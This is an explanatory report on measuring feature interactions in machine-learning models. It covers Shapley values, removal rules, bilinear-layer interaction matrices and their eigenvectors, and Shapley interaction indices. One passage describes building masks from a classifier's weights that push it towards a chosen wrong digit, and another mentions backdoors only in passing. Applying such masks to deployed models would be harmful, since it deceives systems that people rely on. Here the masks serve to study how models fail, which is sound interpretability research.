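# Do Interaction Attributions Show What a Model Computes or Only What It Correlates With?

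## What an interaction is and what counts as the right answer

An interaction attribution is a score for the joint effect of two or more inputs on a machine-learning model's output, beyond what each input does alone. Researchers compute these scores for models that are hard to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Most methods change the trained model's inputs and record how its output changes. A feature is any unit that a method treats as present or absent, such as a pixel, a word, a table column or a direction inside the network. Interaction attributions extend feature attribution, a more common kind of explanation that gives each feature a single score.

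A small function shows what the single scores leave out. The function f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 outputs 3 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 when all inputs are zero. A popular way to divide the 3 among the features is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the widely used method SHAP on this rule. To calculate a feature's Shapley value, we start from all zeros, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and average what that feature's switch adds to the output over all possible orders. Switching x1 always adds 1. Whichever of x2 and x3 is switched later adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each also averages 1.

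The Shapley values are therefore 1, 1 and 1. The function g(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 has the same Shapley values at the same input, although each feature acts alone in g and x2 has no effect in f without x3. Products are the extreme case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a product of d independent features that each average zero. If a method averages over the absent features, every incomplete set of features has value zero, so each feature gets exactly 1/d of the output, whatever its value.

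The same loss occurs in real tabular data. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labelled features by how they act in a given prediction, for example on their own, amplified by other features, or made redundant by them. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45 to 57 percent had different labels.

### The second difference

Water and fertilizer are the stock example in the textbook chapter *Detecting Interaction Effects*: in the right amounts, they raise a crop's yield more together than either would alone. To measure that surplus, evaluate the function four times and take the second difference:

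f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For x2 and x3 in the running example, this gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when x1 is zero and 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 when x1 is one. For x1 and x2, it gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, which is correct because f never combines them.

Under the definition in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), two features do not interact in a function if the function equals a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second. The parts can be nonlinear, so x1² + x2³ has no interaction. Features can also interact without being multiplied together, as x1 and x2 do in sin(x1 + x2) + x1·x3, an example from *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008). In that function, x1 also interacts with x3, but x2 and x3 do not interact with each other.

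Larger sets need more bookkeeping. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Möbius coefficient of S is what remains of v(S) once every smaller subset has had its due:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For a pair, the coefficient m(S) is the second difference. For a triple, it is the output with all three features present, minus the outputs with each pair present, plus the outputs with each single feature present, minus the output with none present. The coefficients of all sets add up to the full output, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of m(S)/|S| over the sets that contain it. The Shapley value of 1 for x2 is therefore half of the coefficient 2 that belongs to x2 and x3 jointly.

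Statisticians arrived at much the same split from another direction. The functional ANOVA writes a function as a constant, plus one term per feature, plus one term per pair, and so on upwards. To get the term for a set, average the function over all features outside the set, then subtract the terms of every smaller subset. If the features of the running example are independent with means μ1, μ2 and μ3, the terms are:

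- constant: μ1 + 2·μ2·μ3
- x1 alone: x1 − μ1
- x2 alone: 2·μ3·(x2 − μ2)
- x3 alone: 2·μ2·(x3 − μ3)
- x2 and x3 jointly: 2·(x2 − μ2)·(x3 − μ3)

All other terms are zero. The table shows both calculations at (1, 1, 1). The Möbius column sets absent features to zero, and the ANOVA column treats each feature as a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1.

| Features in the set | Output v(S), others at zero | Möbius coefficient | Functional ANOVA term |
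|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns each sum to 3, and in both, x2 and x3 are the only interacting pair. The size of the interaction is 2 in one column and 0.5 in the other, and neither value is a mistake. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Möbius coefficient of a set is the ANOVA term evaluated at the input in question, provided both treat absent features the same way. The sizes differ here because the two columns treat absent features differently.

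The same paper gives an example from a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" on its own lowers the score. Its Shapley value is still positive because it has strongly positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

### What it means to take a feature away

The running example takes three numbers and returns one, so it has no output for "x2 alone". Likewise, a neural network that expects a full image has no output for part of one. Any method that perturbs inputs must therefore put something in the empty places, and what it puts there is its removal rule. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) tabulates the choices of more than twenty existing methods. Some fill in zeros, some blur the pixels, some draw replacements from the data, and a few train separate models without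 the feature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) proves that every valid way of splitting a function into additive parts corresponds to some way of removing features, so a method cannot avoid the choice by starting from a decomposition.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sets out versions of the three rules that matter most in what follows.

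- **Fixed baseline.** Absent features take preset values b: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).
- **Marginal.** Absent features take values drawn from the data without regard to the present ones, and the method averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- **Conditional.** The draws for absent features must be consistent with the present ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Each has a drawback. A fixed baseline can hide an interaction. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), for example, "removing" x2 from (1, 1, 1) changes nothing, so the second difference for x2 and x3 is zero and x3 alone is credited with the full 2. Marginal draws can combine values that never occur together in the data, so the method queries the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. The conditional rule avoids such inputs, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution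 it requires is typically unknown, so users have to approximate it.

Whether two features interact, in Friedman and Popescu's sense, depends only on the function, not on any removal rule. The removal rule does affect the size of the interaction score and may affect its sign.

### Model truth and data truth

If a method reports that age and income interact, the claim could be about the function the fitted model computes (model truth) or about the real-world process that produced the data (data truth). *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same distinction and uses the model's behaviour as the standard, even where the model relies on spurious correlations.

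A model can lack an interaction that exists in the data it was fitted to. Friedman and Popescu generated data from a formula with a strong three-way interaction and fitted two models to it. The model that could use interactions had an error of 0.18 against the true formula, while the model restricted to single-feature effects had an error of 0.43. An attribution method that reported no interactions in the restricted model would describe that model correctly but not the data.

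Models also learn interactions that the true process lacks. Friedman and Popescu warned that correlated features can cause this. If the true process contains x2² and the data include a near-copy of x2, say x4, then the product x2·x4 fits almost as well, and even a highly accurate model may contain it. Near-copies can also split an interaction that does exist. Sorokina and colleagues point out that a model may pair x3 sometimes with x2 and sometimes with x4, which leaves two weak interactions where the process has one strong one.

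Noise is the other cause, and it is very common. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none. They train two models on separate halves of the training data and check how much of an interaction in one reappears in the other. On French motor insurance claims, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age with vehicle brand, and the second model reproduced 78 percent of its pattern. Vehicle age with region ranked fifth, and the second model reproduced only 3 percent of its pattern, although the first model did contain both interactions. Replication does not show that an interaction is true of the data, because two models can repeat the same error. Gao and Sun count an interaction as real if the learning algorithm finds it on every sample, even when the true function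 has it on a different, correlated pair.

The distinction determines whether a wrong score counts as the attribution method's error or the model's. Oh ran attribution methods on synthetic functions and then on models fitted to noisy samples from them. One standard method, a pairwise extension of the Shapley value, identified the true pairs with a precision of 1.00 on the true functions and 0.94 to 0.95 on the fitted models. For a purely additive function, it gave every pair a score of zero. On a random forest fitted to data from that function, its largest pair score was about 4 percent of the output's standard deviation. Part of the drop in accuracy may be the method's own error, but part of it is the forest's, and a benchmark based only on the data-generating formula cannot separate the two.

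### Two senses of "merely correlates"

The charge that a score shows only correlation can mean two quite different things.

Interaction, as defined above, does not depend on whether the input features are correlated with each other. Sorokina and colleagues stress this, as do Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. But a score can still pick up such correlations through the removal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi give a function of two features, x and y, that equals y² and ignores x. In their data, x is 5 exactly when y is 5. When both are 5, the conditional rule gives each feature a credit of 11.25, because knowing that either one is 5 is enough to know that the other is too.

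In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional rule still assigned it importance because it correlates with features that were inputs.

The same leak can affect pairs. Suppose the features in the running example follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, and x3 is independent of both. At (1, 1, 1) the conditional rule gives the pair x1 and x3 a coefficient of 1.8, although f never multiplies them. This happens because knowing x1 nearly determines x2, which f does multiply by x3. A fixed baseline of zero and the marginal rule both give that pair zero. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the conditional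 rule generally assigns an interaction even to a plain weighted sum of two correlated features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) concludes from a causal analysis that the conditional rule is the wrong notion of dropping a feature, but Chen and colleagues dispute this for some uses.

In the other sense, a score may track what the model does without matching how its function is put together. Suppose x2 and x3 are always both 0 or both 1 in the data. Then 2·x2·x3 always equals x2 + x3, so f and the additive g give identical outputs. An explanation that describes g predicts f perfectly on this data but is wrong about f's structure. An input with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 would expose the difference, but the data contain no such input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make this complaint about fidelity measures, the usual tests of explanations. These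 measures check whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, and explanations that contradict each other can score about equally well.

Even a correctly computed interaction score may not determine how the features interact. Oh compares two functions of two features. The first outputs 1 if either feature is high, and Oh evaluates it at an input where both are high. The second outputs 1 only if both are high, and Oh evaluates it where only one is. The pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases, even though the features substitute for each other in the first function, while in the second the low feature stops the high one from having any effect.

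From here on, this report judges interaction scores by model truth, meaning whether a score for a set of features measures a joint term that the fitted function contains, up to the known effect of the removal rule. A score obtained by perturbing a finished model may instead reflect dependence among the inputs, or agree with the model's outputs while misdescribing the terms that produce them. For most networks, nobody can check a score against the true terms. Networks built from bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of their input, are an exception, because the coefficient of every pair in such a layer follows directly from its weights.

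## The case for reading interactions from the weights

A score from perturbing inputs depends on which inputs the researcher perturbs. The sample may be unrepresentative, and a network can respond to unusual inputs in ways the sample doesn't reveal. The weights, by contrast, fix the output for every possible input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) write in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* that existing estimates of interactions inside language models, which rely on linear and gradient-based approximations, "offer weak guarantees of generalization". CompInterp, a project that builds whole networks out of readable layers, adds in a tutorial that input-based methods can miss learned behaviour even when they run on the full training set. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give the example of backdoors, responses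 that a network has learned to give only to a particular trigger.

In most networks, the weights determine the interactions, but you can't read the interactions directly from them. A standard layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a unit that computes max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) from inputs that are 0 or 1. The second difference for x1 and x2 is 0 when x3 is 0 and 1 when x3 is 1. How x1 and x2 combine depends on x3, so the weights can't contain a single number that describes it.

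Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, calls ReLU layers "fully nonlinear". He treats ReLU as a multiplier that is either 0 or 1 for each weighted sum. Finding out which it is requires running the network on the input, so the explanation presupposes the computation it was meant to explain. He proposes using bilinear layers instead, an older design that loses little accuracy in the language models tested so far. Their multiplier is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, so the output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and a researcher can study each pair separately. Sharkey hopes that this will eventually let people draw conclusions about a model's behaviour without running it. His note contains the algebra but no experiments.

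### From two weight matrices to one table of pairs

A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results element by element:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each element of the result is one hidden unit. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to a unit, its value is (w·x)(v·x), a product of two weighted sums. Multiplying out the brackets gives

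(w·x)(v·x) = Σ w_i · v_j · x_i · x_j, summed over all i and j

The numbers w_i·v_j form a square table, the outer product wvᵀ, with one entry for each ordered pair of inputs. Every hidden unit has its own table, and stacking the tables gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, with entries B_aij = w_ai·v_aj, where a numbers the units. Pearce and colleagues call this array the bilinear tensor, and it fully specifies what the layer computes.

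People usually want to explain an output, such as a classifier's score for the digit 5, and not a single hidden unit. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the vector u holds the weights of that sum, then adding up the units' tables with the same weights gives one table for the output:

Q = Σ u_a · w_a·v_aᵀ, summed over the units a

output = xᵀQx = Σ Q_ij · x_i · x_j, summed over all i and j

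Q is the interaction matrix, and the vector u is the output direction. u can correspond to one of the model's own outputs, the difference between two class scores, or a direction inside the network that later layers use. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of layer, calls the same weighted sum the "task-specific interaction operator".

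Q still has one redundancy, because Q_23 and Q_32 both multiply x2·x3 and only their sum affects the output. The convention is to replace both entries in each such pair with their average, which turns Q into the symmetric matrix (Q + Qᵀ)/2. This discards a matrix A with A_ij = −A_ji, whose terms cancel in pairs, so xᵀAx is zero for every x. The coefficient of x_i·x_j in the output is then 2·Q_ij for i ≠ j.

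Each function has only one symmetric matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that two layers with different weights compute the same polynomial if and only if the symmetric parts of those weights match. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, describe interaction matrices as Hessians, which are tables of second derivatives (strictly, the Hessian is 2Q). A quadratic function has the same second derivatives at every input, so the coefficient of a pair of features does not depend on where it is measured or on the values of the other features.

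A layer of this form can produce only products of two inputs. It cannot produce x1 on its own, or a constant. Adding biases b and c solves this:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

The first term on the right holds the products, the bracket holds the linear effects, and the last term is constant. All of them fit into a single matrix if we put a constant 1 in front of the input and add b and c to W and V as an extra column. Q then gains one row and one column. The new entries that pair the constant with a feature give that feature's linear effect, and the entry that pairs the constant with itself gives the constant term. The diagonal entries for the actual features are coefficients of squares such as x2². Under Friedman and Popescu's definition these are single-feature effects, so only the entries that pair two different features are interactions.

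### The running example as a bilinear layer

The function f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 takes two hidden units. With the input (1, x1, x2, x3), the first unit multiplies 1 by x1 and the second multiplies x2 by x3:

- unit 1 has w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0, 0), and its weight in the output is 1
- unit 2 has w = (0, 0, 1, 0) and v = (0, 0, 0, 1), and its weight in the output is 2

The weighted sum of the two outer products has a 1 where the constant meets x1 and a 2 where x2 meets x3. Averaging across the diagonal gives the interaction matrix:

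| | 1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **x1** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **x3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two entries for x2 and x3 add up to 2, the coefficient in the formula. No other pair of features has a nonzero entry.

Training is unlikely to produce weights this tidy. Suppose instead that the first unit computes (1 + 2·x2)·x1 and the second computes x2·(x3 − x1), with the same output weights of 1 and 2. Someone inspecting the units one at a time would conclude that x1 interacts with x2, because both units multiply them. But the first unit contributes +2 to that pair and the second contributes −2, so the two cancel in the output. The layer therefore computes the same f and has the same interaction matrix, which describes the output exactly but not the individual units.

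This calculation uses no data and no removal rule, so neither sense of "merely correlates" applies to it. The entry for x1 and x3 stays at zero however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated, whereas the conditional rule gives x1 and x3 a nonzero score. Even if x2 and x3 always switch on and off together in the data, the interaction matrix shows whether a trained bilinear network contains their product or the additive function that gives the same outputs on that data.

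### Eigenvectors, for when nobody has named the features

Three named features make a readable table. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 300,000 pairs of pixels, and a single pixel means little by itself. Pearce and colleagues therefore break Q into patterns. Any symmetric matrix splits as

Q = Σ λ_i · v_i·v_iᵀ

where the eigenvectors v_i are directions of length one at right angles to each other and the eigenvalues λ_i are ordinary real numbers. (The v_i here are not the rows of V.) The output becomes

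xᵀQx = Σ λ_i · (v_i·x)²

For image inputs, each eigenvector is an image. The layer's output equals the sum, over all the images, of the squared dot product between the input and the image, multiplied by the eigenvalue. This sum has no cross terms to interpret. Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms. In an earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) name two advantages over descriptions learned from a model's activations: the eigenvectors do not depend on data, and they leave no unexplained error.

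An input that matches a picture has the same effect as one that matches its negative, because of the square. An input that matches parts of both gets a small total, because the matches cancel before the squaring.

In the running example, the interaction between x2 and x3 takes two eigenvectors:

2·x2·x3 = ½·(x2 + x3)² − ½·(x2 − x3)²

The first eigenvector has eigenvalue 1 and points along the sum of the two features, and the second has eigenvalue −1 and points along their difference. If only x2 is on, the two terms are ½ and −½ and cancel. If both features are on, the first term is 2 and the second is 0. A product of two separate features therefore appears in this decomposition as a large positive eigenvalue and a negative one of similar size.

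The eigendecomposition still needs an output direction u, which can be computed from the bilinear tensor if there is no obvious candidate. Flattening the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then applying a singular value decomposition, gives the output directions that account for most of the tensor. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. The leading direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5.

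### Tests on image classifiers

The algebra guarantees that Q describes the layer, but only experiments can show whether a few eigenvectors capture most of Q and whether a person will recognise what they represent. Pearce and colleagues tested both questions first on small networks with one bilinear layer.

Pearce and colleagues ran their most direct test on a problem with a known answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper published an image classifier and challenged others to find the hidden rule behind its labels. The rule labeled images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, as "true" if they closely resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, found the rule in the original convolutional network. According to Pearce and colleagues,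 that solution combined several methods and needed both the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, took "true" minus "false" as the output direction, and decomposed Q. The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude were −0.04, 0.02 and −0.02. The leading eigenvector matched the hidden target picture. Its term is squared, so it gives a high score both to images like the target and to images like the target's negative, which matches the task's rule. The smaller eigenvectors appeared to fit quirks of the training set, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting. The network needed biases because it had to compare the similarity with a threshold.

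This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule from weights alone, but the task suited it. The rule "similar to a picture or to its negative" is almost a single squared term, and the eigendecomposition expresses everything in squared terms. A rule with many exceptions would have been a harder test. The method also could not have solved the challenge as Casper set it, because it does not apply to the original network.

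Ordinary digit recognition has no hidden rule to compare with, so the evidence is indirect. Each digit has its own output direction and interaction matrix. In a model with 512 eigenvalues per digit, only a small fraction were noticeably different from zero. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part of the digit. Some eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues responded to shapes that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. In the models of *Weight-based Decomposition*, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent.

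The patterns also recur when models are retrained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues trained models of six sizes, five times each, and compared the leading eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9 among models of the same size, and larger models tended to agree more. Agreement was weaker across sizes. In the earlier paper, the top eigenvectors of models with 30 and 300 internal dimensions had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although some of the matching pictures still looked alike. Like Gao and Sun's replication test, this stability is evidence about the training procedure, and Q would describe each model exactly even if no two models agreed.

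The view's main claim is that weights reveal behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and the closest test of it concerns overfitting. Pearce and colleagues noticed that in models trained without added noise, the leading eigenvectors put large values on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits almost never have ink. Test accuracy gave little sign of this, at 97.6 percent without noise and 98.1 percent with a moderate amount. The researchers then used the eigenvectors to build masks, faint patterns that push the model towards a chosen wrong digit when added to an image. Building them required no training and no runs of the model. One set, which changed only edge pixels active in fewer than 1 percent of the images, caused more errors than randomly shuffled versions of the same masks. Masks built against a model trained with noise also caused more errors than their shuffled versions. Reading the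 weights therefore revealed a weakness that ordinary test images rarely expose.

### Tests on language models

The first layers of a language model take words as input, so their features already have names. *Weight-based Decomposition* examined a one-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The paper ranked the interactions for predicting a quotation mark, each between the current token (a word or punctuation mark) and an earlier token that reaches the bilinear layer through attention. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon, which is the context in which a story opens a quotation.

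Deeper layers have no ready-made units like pixels or table columns, so Pearce and colleagues took their features there from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions seem to have a recognisable meaning. For an output feature with direction u and two input features with directions p and q, the interaction between the input features is pᵀQq. This is the same reading as before, applied to dictionary directions.

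Their main example comes from the fourth layer of a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, again trained on TinyStories. One output feature, which they call "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. The 15 strongest interactions behind it resemble a logical AND. Features that promote negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but either kind alone has almost no effect. So when the model is likely to predict "bad", the word "not" shifts its prediction towards "good".

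The eigenvalues fit this description. Two of them, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. A product of two features gives such a pair, as in the running example, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel, but when a negation feature is also active, the positive term dominates. The activation predicted from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where that feature was active.

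A correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variance, and 0.76 for a little under 60 percent. The full matrix gives the layer's output along this direction exactly, but the AND gate is a summary of that matrix and leaves much of the feature's behaviour unexplained. Pearce and colleagues also say that they cherry-picked the example.

They checked how common such simple structure is. In the six-layer model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, they approximated dictionary features at about two thirds of the models' depth. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with its activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. For nine random features from the largest model, two eigenvectors gave correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, with eight of the nine above 0.7. A product of two features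 typically takes two eigenvectors, so these results suggest that many features depend mainly on one or two combinations of inputs. The results do not show that these combinations mean anything to a person, which the researchers examined only in selected cases.

### Where data and judgement come back in

The method's developers acknowledge several limits. The most important is that the method needs an output direction. In a shallow classifier, the class scores provide one. In a deeper model, the directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary is learned from data. The interaction matrix for such a direction is still exact, but the direction itself depends partly on a dataset.

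In one of Pearce and colleagues' experiments, how simple a model's interactions looked depended on the dictionary used to describe them. They trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The dictionaries reconstructed the layer's activations about equally well, with an error of 0.17 for the shortest training and 0.15 for the longest. But the average correlation between features and their two-eigenvector approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The language model's weights were identical in all five cases, so the difference came from which directions the researchers examined. The choice of input features also affects how simple the interactions look.

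The second limit is that an eigenvector can have more than one meaning. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the leading positive eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to", which any verb could follow, and to text about putting on clothes, which fits "swimsuit". For the digit 1, the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, probably cancels this effect, so someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would misjudge how the model treats a 4. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect more such mixing in language models, where each input contains only a few of the many possible features.

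Part of the problem is that eigenvectors of one matrix must be at right angles, while the concepts a network uses need not be, so the decomposition may spread one concept over several eigenvectors. It may also not be unique. For example, the function 2·x2·x3 + 2·x4·x5 has the eigenvalue 1 twice, so x2 + x3 and x4 + x5 are valid eigenvector directions, but so are many mixtures of the two. The entries of Q still identify both pairs correctly if we already know that x2 to x5 are the right features. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar pattern for dictionaries built from quadratic features, which recover stable input subspaces even though their individual elements vary.

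Depth also makes the weights harder to decompose. Stacked bilinear layers compute higher-degree polynomials, and decomposing the layers one after another produces a number of eigenvectors that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg regard a complete decomposition of this kind as a tool for toy models.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) count only "a handful of very recent works" that focus on analysing this kind of multiplicative structure. Several of these works share researchers. Sharkey coauthored the 2025 experiments, and Dooms worked on both those experiments and the comparison method of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. The claim that a few recognisable patterns account for most of Q in a large model needs replication, though the formula for Q does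 not, since anyone can check it in a few lines.

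## The case for measuring interactions by perturbing inputs

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, so an explanation that differs between them describes how they were built. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) make this a formal requirement called implementation invariance, which says that if two networks agree on every input, they must have the same interaction scores. They use it to reject an earlier method that looks for interactions in a network's first layer, because networks that compute the same function can have very different first layers. A bilinear layer's interaction matrix meets the requirement, but its individual hidden units do not.

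On this view, what a model computes is its mapping from inputs to outputs, and the way to study a mapping is to experiment on it. A researcher who changes x2 and holds everything else fixed has run a controlled experiment. Any change in the output comes from x2, however strongly x2 correlates with x3 in the data. The second difference is the same experiment with two factors. (This argument covers fixed baselines and marginal draws, but not the conditional rule.)

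The experiments are also complete in principle, because with d features, the outputs for all 2^d combinations of present and absent features determine every Möbius coefficient exactly. Ten features take 1,024 runs. Unlike weight reading, which needs a special kind of network, perturbation works on any architecture, including tree ensembles, transformers and a company's model that outsiders can only query. The practical problems are how to summarise 2^d numbers and how to avoid collecting them all.

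### Shapley interactions as averages of the second difference

The second difference of a pair can depend on which other features are present. Call those other features the context T and write the difference for features i and j as

Δ(T) = v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T)

In the running example f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the context makes no difference. For a larger set S, the difference Δ_S(T) has more terms, with alternating signs, and in the empty context it equals the Möbius coefficient m(S). Game theorists have proposed several ways to average Δ_S(T) over contexts.

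Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999:

SII(S) = Σ [|T|! · (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!] · Δ_S(T), summed over all T that share no feature with S

For a pair, this means picking a context size at random between 0 and d − 2, then a random context of that size, and averaging the difference over these random choices. For a single feature, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value.

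The Shapley-Taylor index asks the user to fix a highest order ℓ first. Every set smaller than ℓ receives its Möbius coefficient, and every set of size ℓ receives

STII(S) = Σ [ℓ · |T|! · (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] · Δ_S(T)

For pairs, the total weight falls steadily as the context grows, so small contexts count most.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction. Suppose we want scores e(T), for all sets of up to ℓ features, whose sums reproduce the output for any combination of present features. The Faith-Shap scores minimise

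Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ e(T))², with the inner sum over all T inside S that have at most ℓ features

where μ(S) is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)] and C(d, |S|) counts the sets of that size. The fit must also be exact when no features are present and when all are. This is a polynomial regression, and with ℓ = 1 it returns the Shapley values. Its top-order scores are again averages of Δ_S(T), and for pairs the medium-sized contexts carry the most weight.

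These differences in weighting can change the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people and a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may fail to cooperate. The second difference for a pair is 1.9 if nobody else is there, −1.1 if one other person is, and −0.1 if two or more others are.

| Index, with highest order 2 | Contexts with most weight | Score per person | Score per pair |
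|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | all sizes equally | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | small | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | medium | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Tsai and colleagues think the right answer is close to 1 per person and −0.1 per pair, which favours their own index. These values summarise large groups sensibly, but they don't show that a group of only two achieves something neither person could achieve alone. In a function with no interactions above pairs, such as a single bilinear layer, Δ(T) is constant under a fixed baseline and all three indices give the same pair scores.

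### Why the axioms do not pick a winner

The Shapley value owes much of its popularity to a uniqueness theorem. Four axioms determine it completely:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: features that play the same role get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full output and the output with nothing present.

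All four axioms extend naturally to sets of features, but they no longer determine a unique answer. Take the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, so that the output is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. If only single features may receive credit, symmetry and efficiency force a score of 1/3 each. If pairs may receive credit too, symmetry gives three equal single scores a and three equal pair scores b, and efficiency requires only that 3a + 3b = 1, so any value of a works. The dummy axiom doesn't restrict the choice, since every feature matters, and linearity only extends it to other functions.

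Each index therefore needs a further requirement, and the Shapley interaction index also gives up efficiency.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Total | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | recursion |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | distribution |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | best fit |

Recursion means the score of a pair equals the first feature's score with the second present, minus its score with the second absent. Distribution means the effect of a product of more than ℓ features must go entirely to sets of size ℓ. Tsai and colleagues find both less natural than the original four axioms and argue that the Shapley value already had the best-fit property. Best fit is still a fifth requirement, and in this example it leads to negative scores for features that never lower the output. The choice matters only because the explanation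 stops at pairs. If it also included the triple, both efficient indices would give the triple 1 and everything else 0.

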